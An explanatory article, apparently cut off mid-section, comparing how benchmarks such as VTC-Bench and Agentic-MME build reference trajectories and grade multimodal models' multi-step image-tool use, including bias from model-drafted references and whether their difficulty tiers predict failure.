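# Evaluating Multi-Step Visual Tool Use in Multimodal Language Models: Grading the Trajectory and Grading the Answer

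## What is tested when a model chains image tools?

A multimodal language model takes both images and text as input. Until recently, such a model processed an image once and then answered. Since 2025, the leading models can also use tools on the image before answering, for example to crop a corner, turn a page upright, raise the contrast or count the separate regions of one colour. Some questions require several of these operations in a row, and a few benchmarks now test whether models can do this. The two main ones date from March and April 2026. *VTC-Bench* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds its tasks around operations from OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, while *Agentic-MME* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines image tools with web search. Anyone who builds such a test has to decide whether to grade only the final answer or also the steps that led to it, and the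 same run can score well on one and poorly on the other.

### Why looking once falls short

*V\** (Wu and Xie, 2023) describes the three parts of most multimodal models: a vision encoder that turns the image into numerical features, a projection module that converts those features into a form the language model can take in alongside words, and the language model itself. The encoder is the weak spot. Developers often trained encoders on small pictures, 224 or 336 pixels on a side, and the software shrinks larger ones to fit. When it shrinks a photograph of 2246 by 1582 pixels to 336 by 336, each remaining pixel stands for about 31 of the originals. A price tag in the background becomes a smudge, and later reasoning can't recover the lost detail.

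In *Divide, Conquer and Combine*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2024) cropped very large pictures to several sizes, always centred on the objects in question, and tested four models on them. Accuracy fell for every model as the pictures got larger. Adding a detailed written description of the scene raised accuracy about as much as providing only the key region did. So a crop can help even though it adds no information, because it keeps the relevant part from being shrunk. Newer encoders accept larger pictures, so this limit is now higher. Other tools help by computing an exact number where the model would otherwise estimate, for example by counting regions or measuring an outline.

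### The loop and its two interfaces

A tool call is one request by the model to run an operation with given arguments, such as cropping a particular rectangle. The software around the model runs the operation, and *Vision in the Era of Agents* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. The call returns an observation, which can be a processed image, a number, some text or an error message. After receiving the observation, the model either makes another call or answers.

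*ToolAnchor* (2026) has a compact notation for this. A trajectory, the full record of a run, is the sequence

$$\mathcal{H}_T = (\tau_0, a_0, o_0, \ldots, \tau_T, a_T)$$

in which each $\tau$ is a stretch of reasoning text, each $a$ an action and each $o$ an observation. In every round before the last, the model generates $\tau_t$ and $a_t$ from everything recorded so far, $\mathcal{H}_{t-1}$, and the environment returns $o_t$. The last action, $a_T$, is the answer, and no observation follows it. One can read off from this why long chains are fragile. Each observation becomes part of the input to all later rounds, so a picture that the model turned the wrong way in round one may still be causing trouble in round five.

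Zhu and colleagues instruct the tested models to describe the picture and name the details that need work, apply just one function, examine the result, and repeat until they have enough information to answer. The models get up to 20 rounds. Before starting, a model must also decide whether to call a tool at all. *Act Wisely* (2026) observes that many open-source agents overuse tools whenever tools are available, even on questions that they could answer directly.

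Models can call tools through a function interface or a code interface. Under a function interface, the model receives a list of named tools and fills in their arguments, such as an angle of 15 for `rotate`. Under a code interface, it writes Python, which runs in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). VTC-Bench has both. In its code mode, the listed tool names only describe permitted behaviour. To convert an image to greyscale, the model must write the OpenCV line `cv2.cvtColor(image, cv2.COLOR_BGR2GRAY)`. Calling `colorspace_gray(image)` is a mistake because no such function exists.

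Code gives more freedom, since a script can loop, branch and run several operations, but it also makes the steps harder to grade. Five function calls leave five log entries with names and arguments, whereas one script can do the same work in a single call, so a grader has to find the operations in the code. Wei and colleagues do this with a tracer that parses the executed code into a syntax tree and extracts the image operations from it. They also had to even out differences in libraries and file conventions between sandboxes, which could have favoured one model over another.

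### Counting red coins

Suppose someone photographs a tray of painted coins in poor light with the phone held askew, so the picture is noisy and tilted by 15 degrees. The question is "how many are red?" and the stored answer is seven. The task also has a reference trajectory, a worked solution that a grader can compare with a run. Its toolchain, the ordered sequence of calls, has five steps, all of them operations in VTC-Bench's tool set.

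| Call | What it does | What the model has to set |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate | Turns the picture until the tray lies level | The angle, in degrees clockwise |
| Denoise | Averages pixels across similar-looking patches, so that random specks fade and edges survive | The strength, and how far to search for similar patches |
| In-Range Color | Paints every pixel within a colour range white and all others black, which yields a "mask" | The colour space, and the lower and upper bounds |
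| Morphology | Shrinks and grows the white areas: shrinking first removes specks, growing first fills pinholes | The operation, the size and shape of the brush, the number of passes |
| Connected Components | Groups touching white pixels into regions and returns the regions with their areas and positions | Among other things, whether pixels that touch only at a corner count as touching |

The order of the calls matters more at some steps than at others. Connected Components works on a two-valued image, so an earlier call has to produce the mask. Zhu and colleagues call this strict functional dependency, meaning that one tool's output is a mandatory input of the next. Their version of the tool has its own threshold setting, so a model that passed it the raw photograph would probably get a count of bright patches of any colour instead of an error. Denoise has to come before In-Range Color,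 because noise pushes some red pixels out of the range and some grey ones into it, and the mask no longer contains the colours. Morphology belongs between the mask and the count, because any speck left in the mask would be counted as a coin.

Unlike the other steps, Rotate isn't needed to count the red regions, because a tilt does not change their number. It could also swap places with Denoise with little harm. Rotate would matter if the question were which row of the tray holds the most red coins. The chain begins with it because a picture is usually restored before anything is extracted from it, and Zhu and colleagues chose their tools along those lines. But a run that skips Rotate and answers seven is still a good run, and any comparison with the reference has to account for this.

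### Four ways to get six

Suppose a model counts the red coins and answers six instead of seven. It may have mistaken a red coin in shadow for a brown one and so left it out. It may have chosen the wrong tools, skipping Denoise, so that noise broke one coin's patch in the mask into loose dots and Morphology removed them. It may have used the right tools in the right order but given one of them a wrong argument. Red sits at both ends of the hue scale, so a range at the low end misses a coin whose red leans towards crimson. In the LAB colour space, which has a channel that runs from green to red, one range can catch both. Finally, all five calls may have been correct and the model may have misread the result. OpenCV's own routine counts the background as a region, so a model may subtract one for the background when the tool has already left it out, and answer six.

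Improving the model would require a different remedy in each case, and a developer can't tell from the answer "six" which one is needed. Wei and colleagues make this argument for their own benchmark, with a slightly different list of problems: limited perception, skipped tool calls, incorrect execution such as cropping the wrong region, and redundant trial and error. They argue that inspecting only the final response mixes these problems up.

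The four abilities overlap. A model can hardly place a crop without having seen roughly where to look, and reading a returned mask also requires seeing. Real failures tend to involve more than one ability too. In one run that Zhu and colleagues describe, the model called Draw Circle and Draw Line, neither of which suited the task, and positioned them by its own mistaken impression of the picture without first extracting any coordinates. This run combined errors in seeing, tool choice and arguments. In another run, the model adopted a tool's output as its answer without checking it against the original picture, and missed the target. Separating the abilities still seems worthwhile because some failures involve only one. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), the announcement of the company's o3 and o4-mini models, lists among their limitations that a model may misinterpret what it sees and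 answer wrongly even when its tool calls were correct.

### Two grades for one run

Final-answer grading scores a run only by whether its last answer matches the stored one. In the coin example, a run that answers seven passes, and one that answers six fails. Trajectory grading scores the steps. A grader can compare the model's calls with the five in the reference. It can also look for checkpoints, which are intermediate results or actions that a run must show to earn credit. In the coin example, one checkpoint could be a mask with seven separate white discs. Or the grader can give the whole record to a judge model, a second language model that rates the steps.

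A run might make the first three calls correctly but then choose too wide a brush in Morphology, merging two neighbouring coins and giving an answer of six instead of seven. Final-answer grading would give it no credit, the same as a run that guessed wrong without using any tools, while trajectory grading would give it most of the credit. Another run might call Rotate with an angle of zero and answer seven from the shrunken photograph. It would get full marks for the answer and almost none for the steps.

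Empty calls like that one occur in practice. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) opens with an agent asked what material a glove in a street-food picture is made of. The agent writes and runs a Python snippet that only reloads and displays the original image, then answers. A comparison model without tools gets the answer on its first try. When an answer reached this way is correct, final-answer grading cannot distinguish the run from one in which zooming in revealed the glove's weave. Neither can a trajectory grader, unless it examines what the tool returned and not just whether a tool was called.

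Still, grading only the final answer takes little work, and the score doesn't depend on the route, so the run that skips Rotate loses no points. Grading the steps requires someone to write down in advance what good steps look like, and models may find other good ones.

### A short history, up to 2025

Chains of image operations are older than language models that take images. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) presented VisProg, in which GPT-3, a text-only model, was given a few instructions paired with hand-written programs and then wrote a program for a new instruction without seeing the image. The program could use 20 modules, from face detection to OpenCV routines, and later lines could use the outputs of earlier ones. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) had OpenAI's code model Codex write ordinary Python instead. When asked how many muffins each child in a picture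 should get to be fair, Codex wrote a program that finds the muffins (eight), finds the children (two) and divides. Such a program can branch on what it finds, but the model writes all of it before the first line runs and doesn't revise it if the detector misses a muffin. Chen and colleagues call this a fixed workflow and contrast it with within-task adaptation, where feedback can change the remaining steps. The loop described above is adaptive. *Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) traces the development in five stages, from pipelines built around a text model to vision-language models that explore a picture for themselves.

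The early tests of active looking required only zooming. Wu and Xie's V\*Bench has 191 large photographs with questions about the colour or material of a small object, or the relative position of two. In late 2023, GPT-4V scored 55%, people 99% and random guessing 36%. Wu and Xie's own system, which searched for the object and cropped it, scored 75% with a far smaller language model. In 2024, Wang and colleagues followed with HR-Bench, 200 pictures at 8K resolution, on which the best model scored 63% and people 87%. In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which crop, zoom and rotate pictures while reasoning, without help from separate specialised models. OpenAI reported a score of 95.7% on V\*Bench and described the benchmark as largely solved. That left little for V\*Bench to measure, but it was still unclear whether models could manage chains in which zooming is one of several steps.

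## How are the tasks and their reference trajectories made?

Testing whether models can manage longer chains of tool calls requires questions that a single crop can't answer. Grading the steps also requires a worked solution for every question. Some benchmark builders start with a toolchain and look for a question to fit it. Others start with a picture and a question, or with a detail that a strong model has overlooked. How far a grader can rely on the questions and solutions depends on where the builder started and how much a model wrote.

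### Plan first, question second

One early method, which Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) used in *m&m's*, starts with the plan. They gathered 33 tools: 13 machine-learning models such as image classifiers and speech recognisers, 11 simple image operations and 9 public web services. They joined the tools into a graph, with an arrow from one tool to another wherever the second accepts the kind of data the first outputs. For example, an arrow runs from an image classifier to a Wikipedia search because the classifier returns a text label and the search accepts text. Any path along the arrows is a plan in which each tool can use the output of the one before it.

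They sampled such paths and paired each with a real input, such as a photograph from the ImageNet collection. GPT-4 then wrote requests that the tools could fulfil in sequence, under instructions not to name the tools. For the classifier and the search, a user might ask about the cultural background of a garment in a photograph. The classifier identifies it as a kimono, and the search explains what a kimono is. A rule-based program wrote the plans, copying in the tool names and arguments and linking each call to the output of an earlier one, so no plan can contain an invented tool. GPT-4 only reworded some of the plans' prompts for text and image generators.

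A plan whose parts fit together may still not do what the user wants, so three computer-science students judged all 4,427 pairs of request and plan. Any two students agreed on about 76% of the pairs on average, and the team kept the 1,565 (35%) that all three accepted. The team then ran the accepted plans and dropped 349 (22%) that gave poor results, for instance because a tool in the middle returned an empty string. It dropped another 334 to keep the image generator from dominating, which left 882 tasks for evaluation.

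Ma and colleagues also saw that one request can have several good plans. They looked for interchangeable tools, checked the candidates by hand and combined them into alternative plans. A plan that classifies an image and then generates text has three alternatives, because captioning, visual question answering or object detection could replace the classifier.

The plans are short, though, with at most three tools each, and each plan fixes every step before the first tool runs. This works better for a request like the one about the kimono than for the tray of coins, where the right colour range depends on how the picture looks after Denoise.

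### Damaged pictures and drafted chains

VTC-Bench has longer chains, and Zhu and colleagues wrote its questions before the chains. They sorted their OpenCV operations into four modules. Geometry moves or resizes the picture, with operations such as Rotate and Crop. Enhancement cleans and recolours it, Feature Extraction finds edges, lines and regions, and Drawing traces outlines and measures them. The paper gives the number of tools as 32 in the text and 35 in the caption of the tool table, but the table lists 33. The table has two fewer than its caption because it has one row for all colour conversion, while the instructions for code mode list conversion to greyscale, HSV and LAB as three operations. The discrepancy does not affect the scores.

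The pictures come from the web, the data-sharing site Kaggle and older benchmarks, including HR-Bench. Human annotators wrote new questions for them, and the team often made the pictures worse on purpose. It rotated or mirrored pictures for the tasks about fine detail, and erased the printed values from charts so that a model has to measure the bars. It added blur and uneven lighting to pictures for the colour tasks, and several kinds of damage at once to pictures for the text-reading tasks, though a person can still read the words. For other tasks, the team chose pictures that were already difficult, with haze, poor light or overlapping objects. The set has 680 questions in nine tasks, from 45 on spatial relations to 110 on geometry, and 538 of the questions are multiple-choice.

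Damaging a picture gives a model a reason to use tools, and it makes a picture from a public dataset less familiar to a model that was trained on it. It also affects the reference trajectory, because if the team has rotated a picture by 30 degrees, rotating it back is the obvious first step, even when the answer doesn't depend on it, as with the tray of coins.

Annotators first wrote an answer to each question, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 checked those answers. Gemini 3 Pro then drafted a reference toolchain for each question. Researchers reviewed and corrected the drafts by hand, then checked each other's work. The finished chains contain 3,428 calls, with a mean of 5.04 per question, a median of 5 and a range of 1 to 10.

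The average chain uses 4.97 different tools, almost as many as it has calls. Across the whole benchmark, only about 50 calls repeat a tool already used in the same chain. This is odd for work on pictures, since someone inspecting three corners of a photograph will crop three times. The references look more like textbook pipelines, with one operation for each purpose, than like records of someone searching a picture. This may be because a model drafted them, and models asked for a plan tend to produce a tidy one.

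### When a tested model writes the drafts

Gemini 3 Pro is also one of the 19 models the team evaluated, and it scored highest, at 51.2%. The drafting may have helped it.

It can't have had much effect on that score, which depends on final answers and not on chains. The answer checks could have had some effect. Someone presumably rechecked an answer when an annotator and Gemini 3 Pro disagreed, but nobody had a reason to when both made the same mistake, so the wrong answer stayed in the key. Any errors left in the key are therefore more likely to match the answers of the two checking models than those of the other 17. There are probably few such errors, because the answers went through human annotators and two rounds of review.

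The chains are more exposed to bias from the model that drafted them. Reviewers tend to correct a plausible draft rather than start over, so a chain can survive even if a shorter or quite different one would work as well. Any score for closeness to the reference would then favour the drafting model, and perhaps Gemini 3 Flash, which is from the same family.

Zhu and colleagues compared the number of calls in each run with the number in the reference, which allows a rough check. Gemini 3 Pro was off by 3.87 calls on average, Gemini 3 Flash by 3.26 and Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model from Alibaba, by 3.02, so the drafting model had no advantage in matching the reference's length. But length is a crude measure, because two chains of five calls can have nothing else in common. A better check would be to have people, or an unrelated model, draft chains for a sample of the questions and see whether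 the ranking changes.

When Gemini 3 Pro solved the tasks itself, it made an average of 1.84 calls that led to its answer, while the references based on its drafts have about five. Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap for Gemini 3 Flash and attributed it to the model stopping too early. That may well be true of many runs, but some references may also contain unnecessary steps that look reasonable in a plan. Testing this would require removing steps from a reference and checking whether the answer can still be reached.

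Scores rose when the team gave the tested model the reference, and they cite this as evidence that the references are sound. The rise shows that the chains are useful on average, but it doesn't rule out a wrong chain in a particular task or a superfluous step. A list of five suitable tools out of more than 30 would probably help a model even if the order were wrong.

*M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also combines models with human review to produce its reference trajectories. One component of the pipeline executes a task, another judges the result, and people then verify the trajectories.

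Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenVisTool*, left out the human reviewer and used a mechanical test. Their trajectories are meant as training examples, but the test would suit references too. A strong model, Qwen3.5-Plus, solves a question with tools and without access to the stored answer. If it answers correctly, the team give its tool calls and observations to a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, and hold back the reasoning and the answer. They keep the trajectory if

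$$\bar{p}_{\text{tool}} - \bar{p}_0 \geq 0.25$$

where $\bar{p}_0$ is the share of four attempts that the smaller model gets right from the picture alone, and $\bar{p}_{\text{tool}}$ is its share in four attempts with the recorded calls and observations. A trajectory full of idle calls should fail, because its observations contain nothing that helps another model. In this way the team collected 42,048 trajectories with about seven calls each.

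Four attempts is a small sample, however. The team had already kept only questions that the smaller model got right at most twice in four attempts, and they reused those four attempts as the baseline. Suppose the model gets a question right half the time, with or without the trajectory. If the question passed the screening, the four new attempts will still beat the baseline about half the time, and the useless trajectory will be kept. More attempts and a fresh baseline would make the test much better at rejecting useless trajectories.

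### Working backwards from a missed detail

For Agentic-MME, Wei and colleagues had annotators find the visual evidence before writing the question. The benchmark has 418 tasks, 13 image operations and four web tools. An annotator picks a large, cluttered picture from the web and asks a strong model such as Gemini 3 Pro to describe it in full. The annotator then looks for something that the description omits or gets wrong, such as the name on a small sign, and crops or brightens the picture until the sign is legible. The annotator shows the processed picture to the same model and writes a question that depends on the sign only if the model now reads it correctly.

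The annotator also records each step of the solution, with a sentence about its purpose and the operation that carries it out. If the step produces a new picture, the record includes that picture, a test question about it (for instance, which road name it shows) and the expected answer. If the step is a web search, the record includes the keywords, the address of a page that a person has checked, and the fact to be found there. The checkpoints are based on these entries.

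One task shows a room with clipboards on the wall. The question asks for the fraction of clipboards that hold pages, multiplied by the number of ceiling lights and by the number of horizontal panels on the radiator. The reference has three crops followed by a calculation. The wall has 21 clipboards, 11 of them with pages, the ceiling has 3 lights and the radiator has 8 panels, so the answer is

$$\tfrac{11}{21} \times 3 \times 8 \approx 12.57$$

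A run that gives 11.43 has probably missed one clipboard with pages. A grader can confirm this by checking the recorded intermediate counts. The solution also uses the same tool three times in a row, which is rare in VTC-Bench's chains.

At least two other people then attempt each task without seeing the reference. They may use an image viewer, a browser and a model that has no tools. If their answers differ from the author's, the team rewrite the question, or discard it if they can't agree. Once they agree on the answer, they also review the recorded steps.

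The last check uses a model instead of people. The team walk Gemini 3 Pro through the reference trajectory, giving it the correct result at the key steps, such as the right crop or the right passage from a web page. They keep the task only if the model then reaches the right answer. In the clipboard task, the model would receive the three crops and would still have to count and multiply. The check is meant to remove tasks whose evidence is illegible even after perfect tool use, because failing them doesn't show how well a model uses tools.

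Wei and colleagues conclude that a failure in the actual test comes from poor tool execution or planning, not from an inability to process the evidence. This follows for Gemini 3 Pro, though one success doesn't guarantee another, but not for weaker models. A small open model may miscount the clipboards even in a perfect crop, which would be a failure of perception.

Using Gemini 3 Pro for both purposes also affects how hard the benchmark is for different models. The annotators looked for details that Gemini 3 Pro missed, which puts it at a disadvantage compared with models that miss different details. The solvability check favours it, because the check removes tasks that Gemini 3 Pro couldn't finish even with help.

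The scores without tools suggest that the disadvantage is real. Gemini 3 Pro answered 30.2% of the Agentic-MME tasks without tools, fewer than Qwen3-VL-235B (31.9%) and far fewer than Gemini 3 Flash (39.8%). On VTC-Bench, whose tasks were not chosen based on Gemini 3 Pro's mistakes, it got 44.4% without tools, close to Gemini 3 Flash (46.5%) and well ahead of the two versions of Qwen3-VL-235B (35% and 36%). Agentic-MME therefore probably exaggerates how much Gemini 3 Pro gains from tools. Gemini 3 Pro's score there rose by 26 points with tools, to 56.3%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose by 12.

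Annotation took more than 10 person-hours per task, or over 4,000 hours for all 418 tasks, which is about two years of full-time work for one person. So much labor per task keeps a benchmark small, and the hardest of this one's three levels has only about 80 tasks. The human solutions contain 899 tool calls, an average of 2.15 per task. Wei and colleagues report over 2,000 checkpoints, but their averages for each level imply a total of about 1,750.

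### Does the task need the picture and the tools?

However a task was made, a model may be able to solve it without the visual tool use the task is meant to test. It might infer the answer from the wording of the question or read it off the unprocessed image. Builders can test for the first by removing the image and for the second by removing the tools.

When Wei and colleagues removed the pictures, Gemini 3 Flash answered 2.63% of the 418 tasks correctly (11 tasks) and GPT-5-mini 1.44% (6 tasks). So the question text reveals little about the answers, and the models haven't memorised them. Lucky guesses are also rare, because the model has to produce each answer itself as a short string. Guessing works much better on VTC-Bench, which has multiple-choice questions. If these have four options each, a model that guesses on them and fails all the other questions would score about 20%.

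To test the need for tools, the team ran two models on Agentic-MME under four conditions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Available tools | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 31.9 |
| Image tools only | 47.6 | 36.9 |
| Web search only | 46.7 | 37.1 |
| Both | 52.2 | 42.9 |

Both kinds of tool help, and having both is best. But Gemini 3 Flash without any tools already reaches three quarters of the score it gets with all of them, so Wei and colleagues' inference that the tasks "genuinely require active tool use" is too strong for many of the tasks.

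The annotators built every question around something that a strong model had missed, but the model had missed it while describing the whole picture. Someone describing a crowded street will leave out most of the shop signs, but may still read a particular one correctly when asked about it. A stricter procedure would give each finished question to several models without tools and drop it if they often answered correctly.

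On the hardest level, the team found that having both kinds of tool helped more than the separate gains from each would suggest. Qwen3-VL-235B gained 12 points with both, while its separate gains add up to less than 3. This fits the team's aim of writing tasks that neither kind can solve alone, but the improvement is only from 6 correct answers to about 15. For Gemini 3 Flash, the difference was small, with a joint gain of 12.0 points and separate gains adding up to 10.5.

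Xiang and colleagues used a procedure close to the stricter one to build their own benchmark in August 2026. They took existing questions about charts and tables and ran three strong models on each question, five times with tools and five times without. They kept a question if tools raised at least one model's accuracy by 0.4, or two more correct answers out of five. This left 110 of 2,162 chart questions and 126 of 5,522 table questions, though the team also left out parts of one table source. Strong models evidently gain little from tools on most questions in these well-known collections.

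Some of the questions passed the filter by luck. If each of the three models answers a question correctly half the time, with or without tools, the chance that at least one of them shows a gain of 0.4 or more is about 43%. If the gain has to exceed 0.4, as the paper's appendix states, the chance is still about 16%.

Two models that took no part in the selection also answered more than half of the selected chart questions without tools. GPT-5.5 scored 63.3% without tools and 66.6% with them. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, went from 50.9% to 64.3%. Apart from luck, the likely reason is that the need for a tool depends on the model. One model may need a crop to read a label that another can read without one. As models improve, they will also need tools for fewer of the questions in VTC-Bench and Agentic-MME, and a reference trajectory that was once the only way to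 an answer may become unnecessary.

### Errors that survive review

Even careful benchmark builders leave mistakes in their references. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs from four benchmarks for general tool calling, not image tools. The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 cases (18.5%). The causes included wrong stored answers and graders that accepted only one trajectory.

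In one of these cases, a user wants to cancel two flight reservations and asks what the *other* upcoming flights cost. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent answers $708. It makes all five expected tool calls and leaves the database in the expected state. The run still fails because the grader looks for the text "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights.

The 18.5% rate doesn't carry over to visual benchmarks, because their tasks and graders are different. But a similar audit of them would be feasible. The experts needed 89 hours in total, or about 11 minutes per run, while writing one Agentic-MME task takes at least 10 hours.

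Agentic-MME has a small error of this kind in one of its published examples. The task is to calculate the cost of tiling a bathroom wall, and the reference estimates 71 rows and 99 columns of tiles. It gives the product as 7,075, but 71 times 99 is 7,029. The question asks for the number of tiles to one significant figure, which is 7,000 either way, so the stored answer of £326.67 is correct and final-answer grading is unaffected. But a grader that compared the tile count with the reference would mark down a run that had multiplied correctly.

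A reference with many recorded steps has more places for such errors than a stored answer. It also takes more work to write and check, as a comparison of the four main methods shows.

| Route | Who writes the reference | What it stores | What it costs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m&m's (Ma and colleagues) | A rule-based program; three students approve or reject | Tools and arguments, one to three calls, plus alternative plans | Three human votes on each of 4,427 pairs | An approved plan gives poor results when run; the sequence of tools can't change in the light of earlier outputs |
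| VTC-Bench (Zhu and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Pro drafts; researchers correct | A chain of one to ten calls | One draft and a manual review for each of 680 questions | The chain keeps the habits of a model that also takes the test; superfluous steps |
| Agentic-MME (Wei and colleagues) | Human annotators, with a model to find missed details and check solvability | Purpose, operation, processed picture and test question for each step; keywords and pages for searches | Over 10 person-hours per task | One model's blind spots decide what counts as hard; slips in intermediate values |
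| OpenVisTool (Xiang and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-Plus; a smaller model tests the result | Reasoning, calls, observations and answer | One run by the strong model and eight attempts by the smaller one | Useless trajectories pass by luck |

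## Do the difficulty levels predict where models fail?

VTC-Bench and Agentic-MME sort their tasks into three difficulty grades. If the grades are sound, a model's scores should fall from the first to the third, and a sharp drop should point to the skill the model lacks. Scores do fall in order in Agentic-MME, but they mostly don't in VTC-Bench, where most models do worst on the tasks meant to be the most basic.

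### The tiers of VTC-Bench

Zhu and colleagues arrange their nine task types in a "cognitive hierarchy" meant to progress from passive seeing to active reasoning.

| Tier | Tasks, with number of questions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Visual perception enhancement | Robust OCR (50), Perceptual Restoration (50), Attention Focusing (45) | 145 |
| 2. Quantitative visual estimation | Measurement (105), Color (90), Counting (85) | 280 |
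| 3. Compositional visual reasoning | Math (110), Chart (100), Spatial Reasoning (45) | 255 |

In Robust OCR (optical character recognition), a first-tier task, the model has to read text in a damaged picture. It should clean up the picture first, for instance by turning it into pure black and white. Counting, a second-tier task, uses crowded or overlapping objects, which the model has to separate before it counts the regions. Math, a third-tier task, uses geometry problems in which the model must work out where an auxiliary line belongs and draw it.

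The later tiers are meant to include the work of the earlier ones. A chart question, for example, requires restoring the picture, reading it and drawing an inference. A third-tier question can still be easier than a first-tier one, because some pictures are harder to restore than others and the first tier has some of the worst ones.

The paper gives scores only by task, so the tier scores below are calculated from its results table. Multiplying each task's percentage by its number of questions gives the number of right answers, and adding these up gives the total for the tier. Without tools, GPT-5.2 got 12, 15 and 11 questions right in the three tasks of the first tier, or 38 out of 145 (26.2%).

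| Model | Tools | Tier 1 (%) | Tier 2 (%) | Tier 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 26.2 | 37.9 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Code | 31.0 | 46.1 | 50.6 |
| o3 | None | 26.2 | 36.4 | 30.2 |
| o3 | Code | 31.0 | 38.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (Thinking) | None | 22.8 | 41.1 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (Thinking) | Code | 28.3 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 49.0 | 42.1 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Code | 57.9 | 47.5 | 51.4 |
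| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 46.9 | 47.9 | 44.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Code | 58.6 | 49.3 | 47.5 |

Only the last row has the expected order, and its second and third tiers are less than two points apart. With 145 questions, chance can move a score by seven or eight points either way, so small gaps mean little. But the overall pattern is clear. In the same calculation for all 19 models without tools, 17 score lowest on the first tier, all except the two Gemini 3 models.

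Zhu and colleagues say models do well in the first tier because coarse operations such as rotating or mirroring are enough. Their example is GPT-4o, which gained 14 points on Perceptual Restoration under the function interface, reaching 36% with seven more right answers out of 50. They also notice that scores recover in the third tier, citing Gemini 3 Pro's gain of almost 18 points on Spatial Reasoning, or eight more right answers out of 45.

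### How much is due to guessing?

Part of the reversal probably comes from the form of the answers. Robust OCR and Attention Focusing, which make up two thirds of the first tier, ask for open answers, while the paper lists the other seven tasks as multiple-choice, where guessing pays off. If each question has four options, and a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is

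$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{4s-1}{3}.$$

With this correction, GPT-5.2's scores without tools are nearly the same across the three tiers, at about 18%, 17% and 19%. With code they become 23%, 28% and 34%, so the order is still reversed but the gap is smaller. Gemini 3 Pro's scores with code become 51%, 30% and 35%, and the first tier now looks much the easiest. These figures are rough because the number of options is an assumption and some of the other tasks must have open questions too, since the benchmark has 142 open questions, 47 more than those two tasks contain.

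Even after the correction, the first tier is easy for one leading model and hard for another. Scores vary most on Attention Focusing, which asks about fine details in rotated or mirrored pictures. Without tools, Qwen3-VL 32B Thinking answered 2 of the 45 questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 23. With the function interface, Gemini 3 Pro answered 33. A tier's difficulty therefore depends heavily on how well the model perceives images, which a fixed ranking of tasks cannot capture.

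### The levels of Agentic-MME

Wei and colleagues graded their tasks by the interaction a reasonable solution needs. Level 1 takes a single image operation. For example, one crop is enough to read the first line on a blackboard in the background ("Eat. Drink. Talk."). Level 2 takes a short sequence of steps and may include a web search. In one task, the model has to read a shopping mall's name off a sign and then look up which of its restaurants closed in March 2025.

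At Level 3, image work and search depend on each other. In one task, the model has to find a brand founded in France after the Second World War, then the older brand to its right. The first is Dior. The second sign is blurred and partly hidden, so a crop shows only fragments of letters and a golden fleece logo. The model has to search for candidates, compare them with the crop and identify the brand as Brooks Brothers. It then has to find the year the firm was founded, the state that joined the United States that year, and that state's minimum wage in 2025, which is $15.

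| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 418 tasks | 48.6% | 32.1% | 19.4% |
| Tool calls in the human solution | 1.21 | 2.42 | 4.07 |
| People, correct answers | 99.0% | 92.6% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, function interface | 70.6% | 47.4% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, code interface | 64.8% | 41.8% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no tools | 42.9% | 24.6% | 7.5% |

Every model the team tested scores lower as the level rises, under both interfaces, so the levels do predict how often models fail. (The paper's abstract gives the 23.0% alongside an overall score of 56.3%, but the two come from different interfaces.) The levels are less useful for explaining why models fail, because the tasks change in kind as well as length. Web search becomes important from Level 2 on, and a model may fail a Level 3 task because it searches badly, even if it handles images well.

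The scores without tools make the cause even harder to identify. From Level 1 to Level 3, Gemini 3 Pro drops by 37 points with the function interface and by 35 points without tools. If trouble with chaining calls were the main reason, the decline should be much steeper with tools. Perhaps the hardest tasks require more facts, some of which are not in the image. A score of 7.5% also leaves little room for a further drop, so the comparison is inconclusive.

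Level 1 is not purely visual either. Search tools alone raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on Level 1 from 55.8% to 65.6%, slightly more than image tools alone did. A few Level 1 tasks have checkpoints for search, and the extra rounds may also have given the model more time to reason about the image.

### Four ways for a chain to be harder

A task can be hard because it has many steps, because each step needs the exact output of the one before, because the arguments have to be precise, or because the image is poor. In the coin example, a second tray would add steps, and counting from a mask makes the last step depend on an earlier one. Two coins that nearly touch require a more carefully chosen brush in Morphology, and worse lighting would degrade the image without adding tool calls.

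The number of steps hardly varies between VTC-Bench's tiers, and reference chains often have four to six calls in all nine tasks. The first tier mainly uses poor-quality images, while Zhu and colleagues say the second tests whether models choose tools and arguments precisely. Results differ between tasks even within the second tier. With code, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 38% to 50% on Color and from 46% to 54% on Measurement, but fell from 42% to 36% on Counting. Agentic-MME's levels change both the number of steps and the dependence between them at the same time.

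How much a step depends on earlier ones can matter far more than how many steps a task has. *Multi-Modal Agents for Power Distribution Defect Detection* (2026) tests agents that first recognise a defect in power equipment and then grade it. The agents graded only 32% to 43% of all cases correctly, but 90% to 93% of the cases where they had recognised the defect. Most of the grading errors therefore came from failures to recognise the defect.

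### The arithmetic of compounding

The usual explanation for why long chains fail is that small errors multiply. If a chain has $n$ steps, each succeeds with probability $p$, and all of them must succeed, then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

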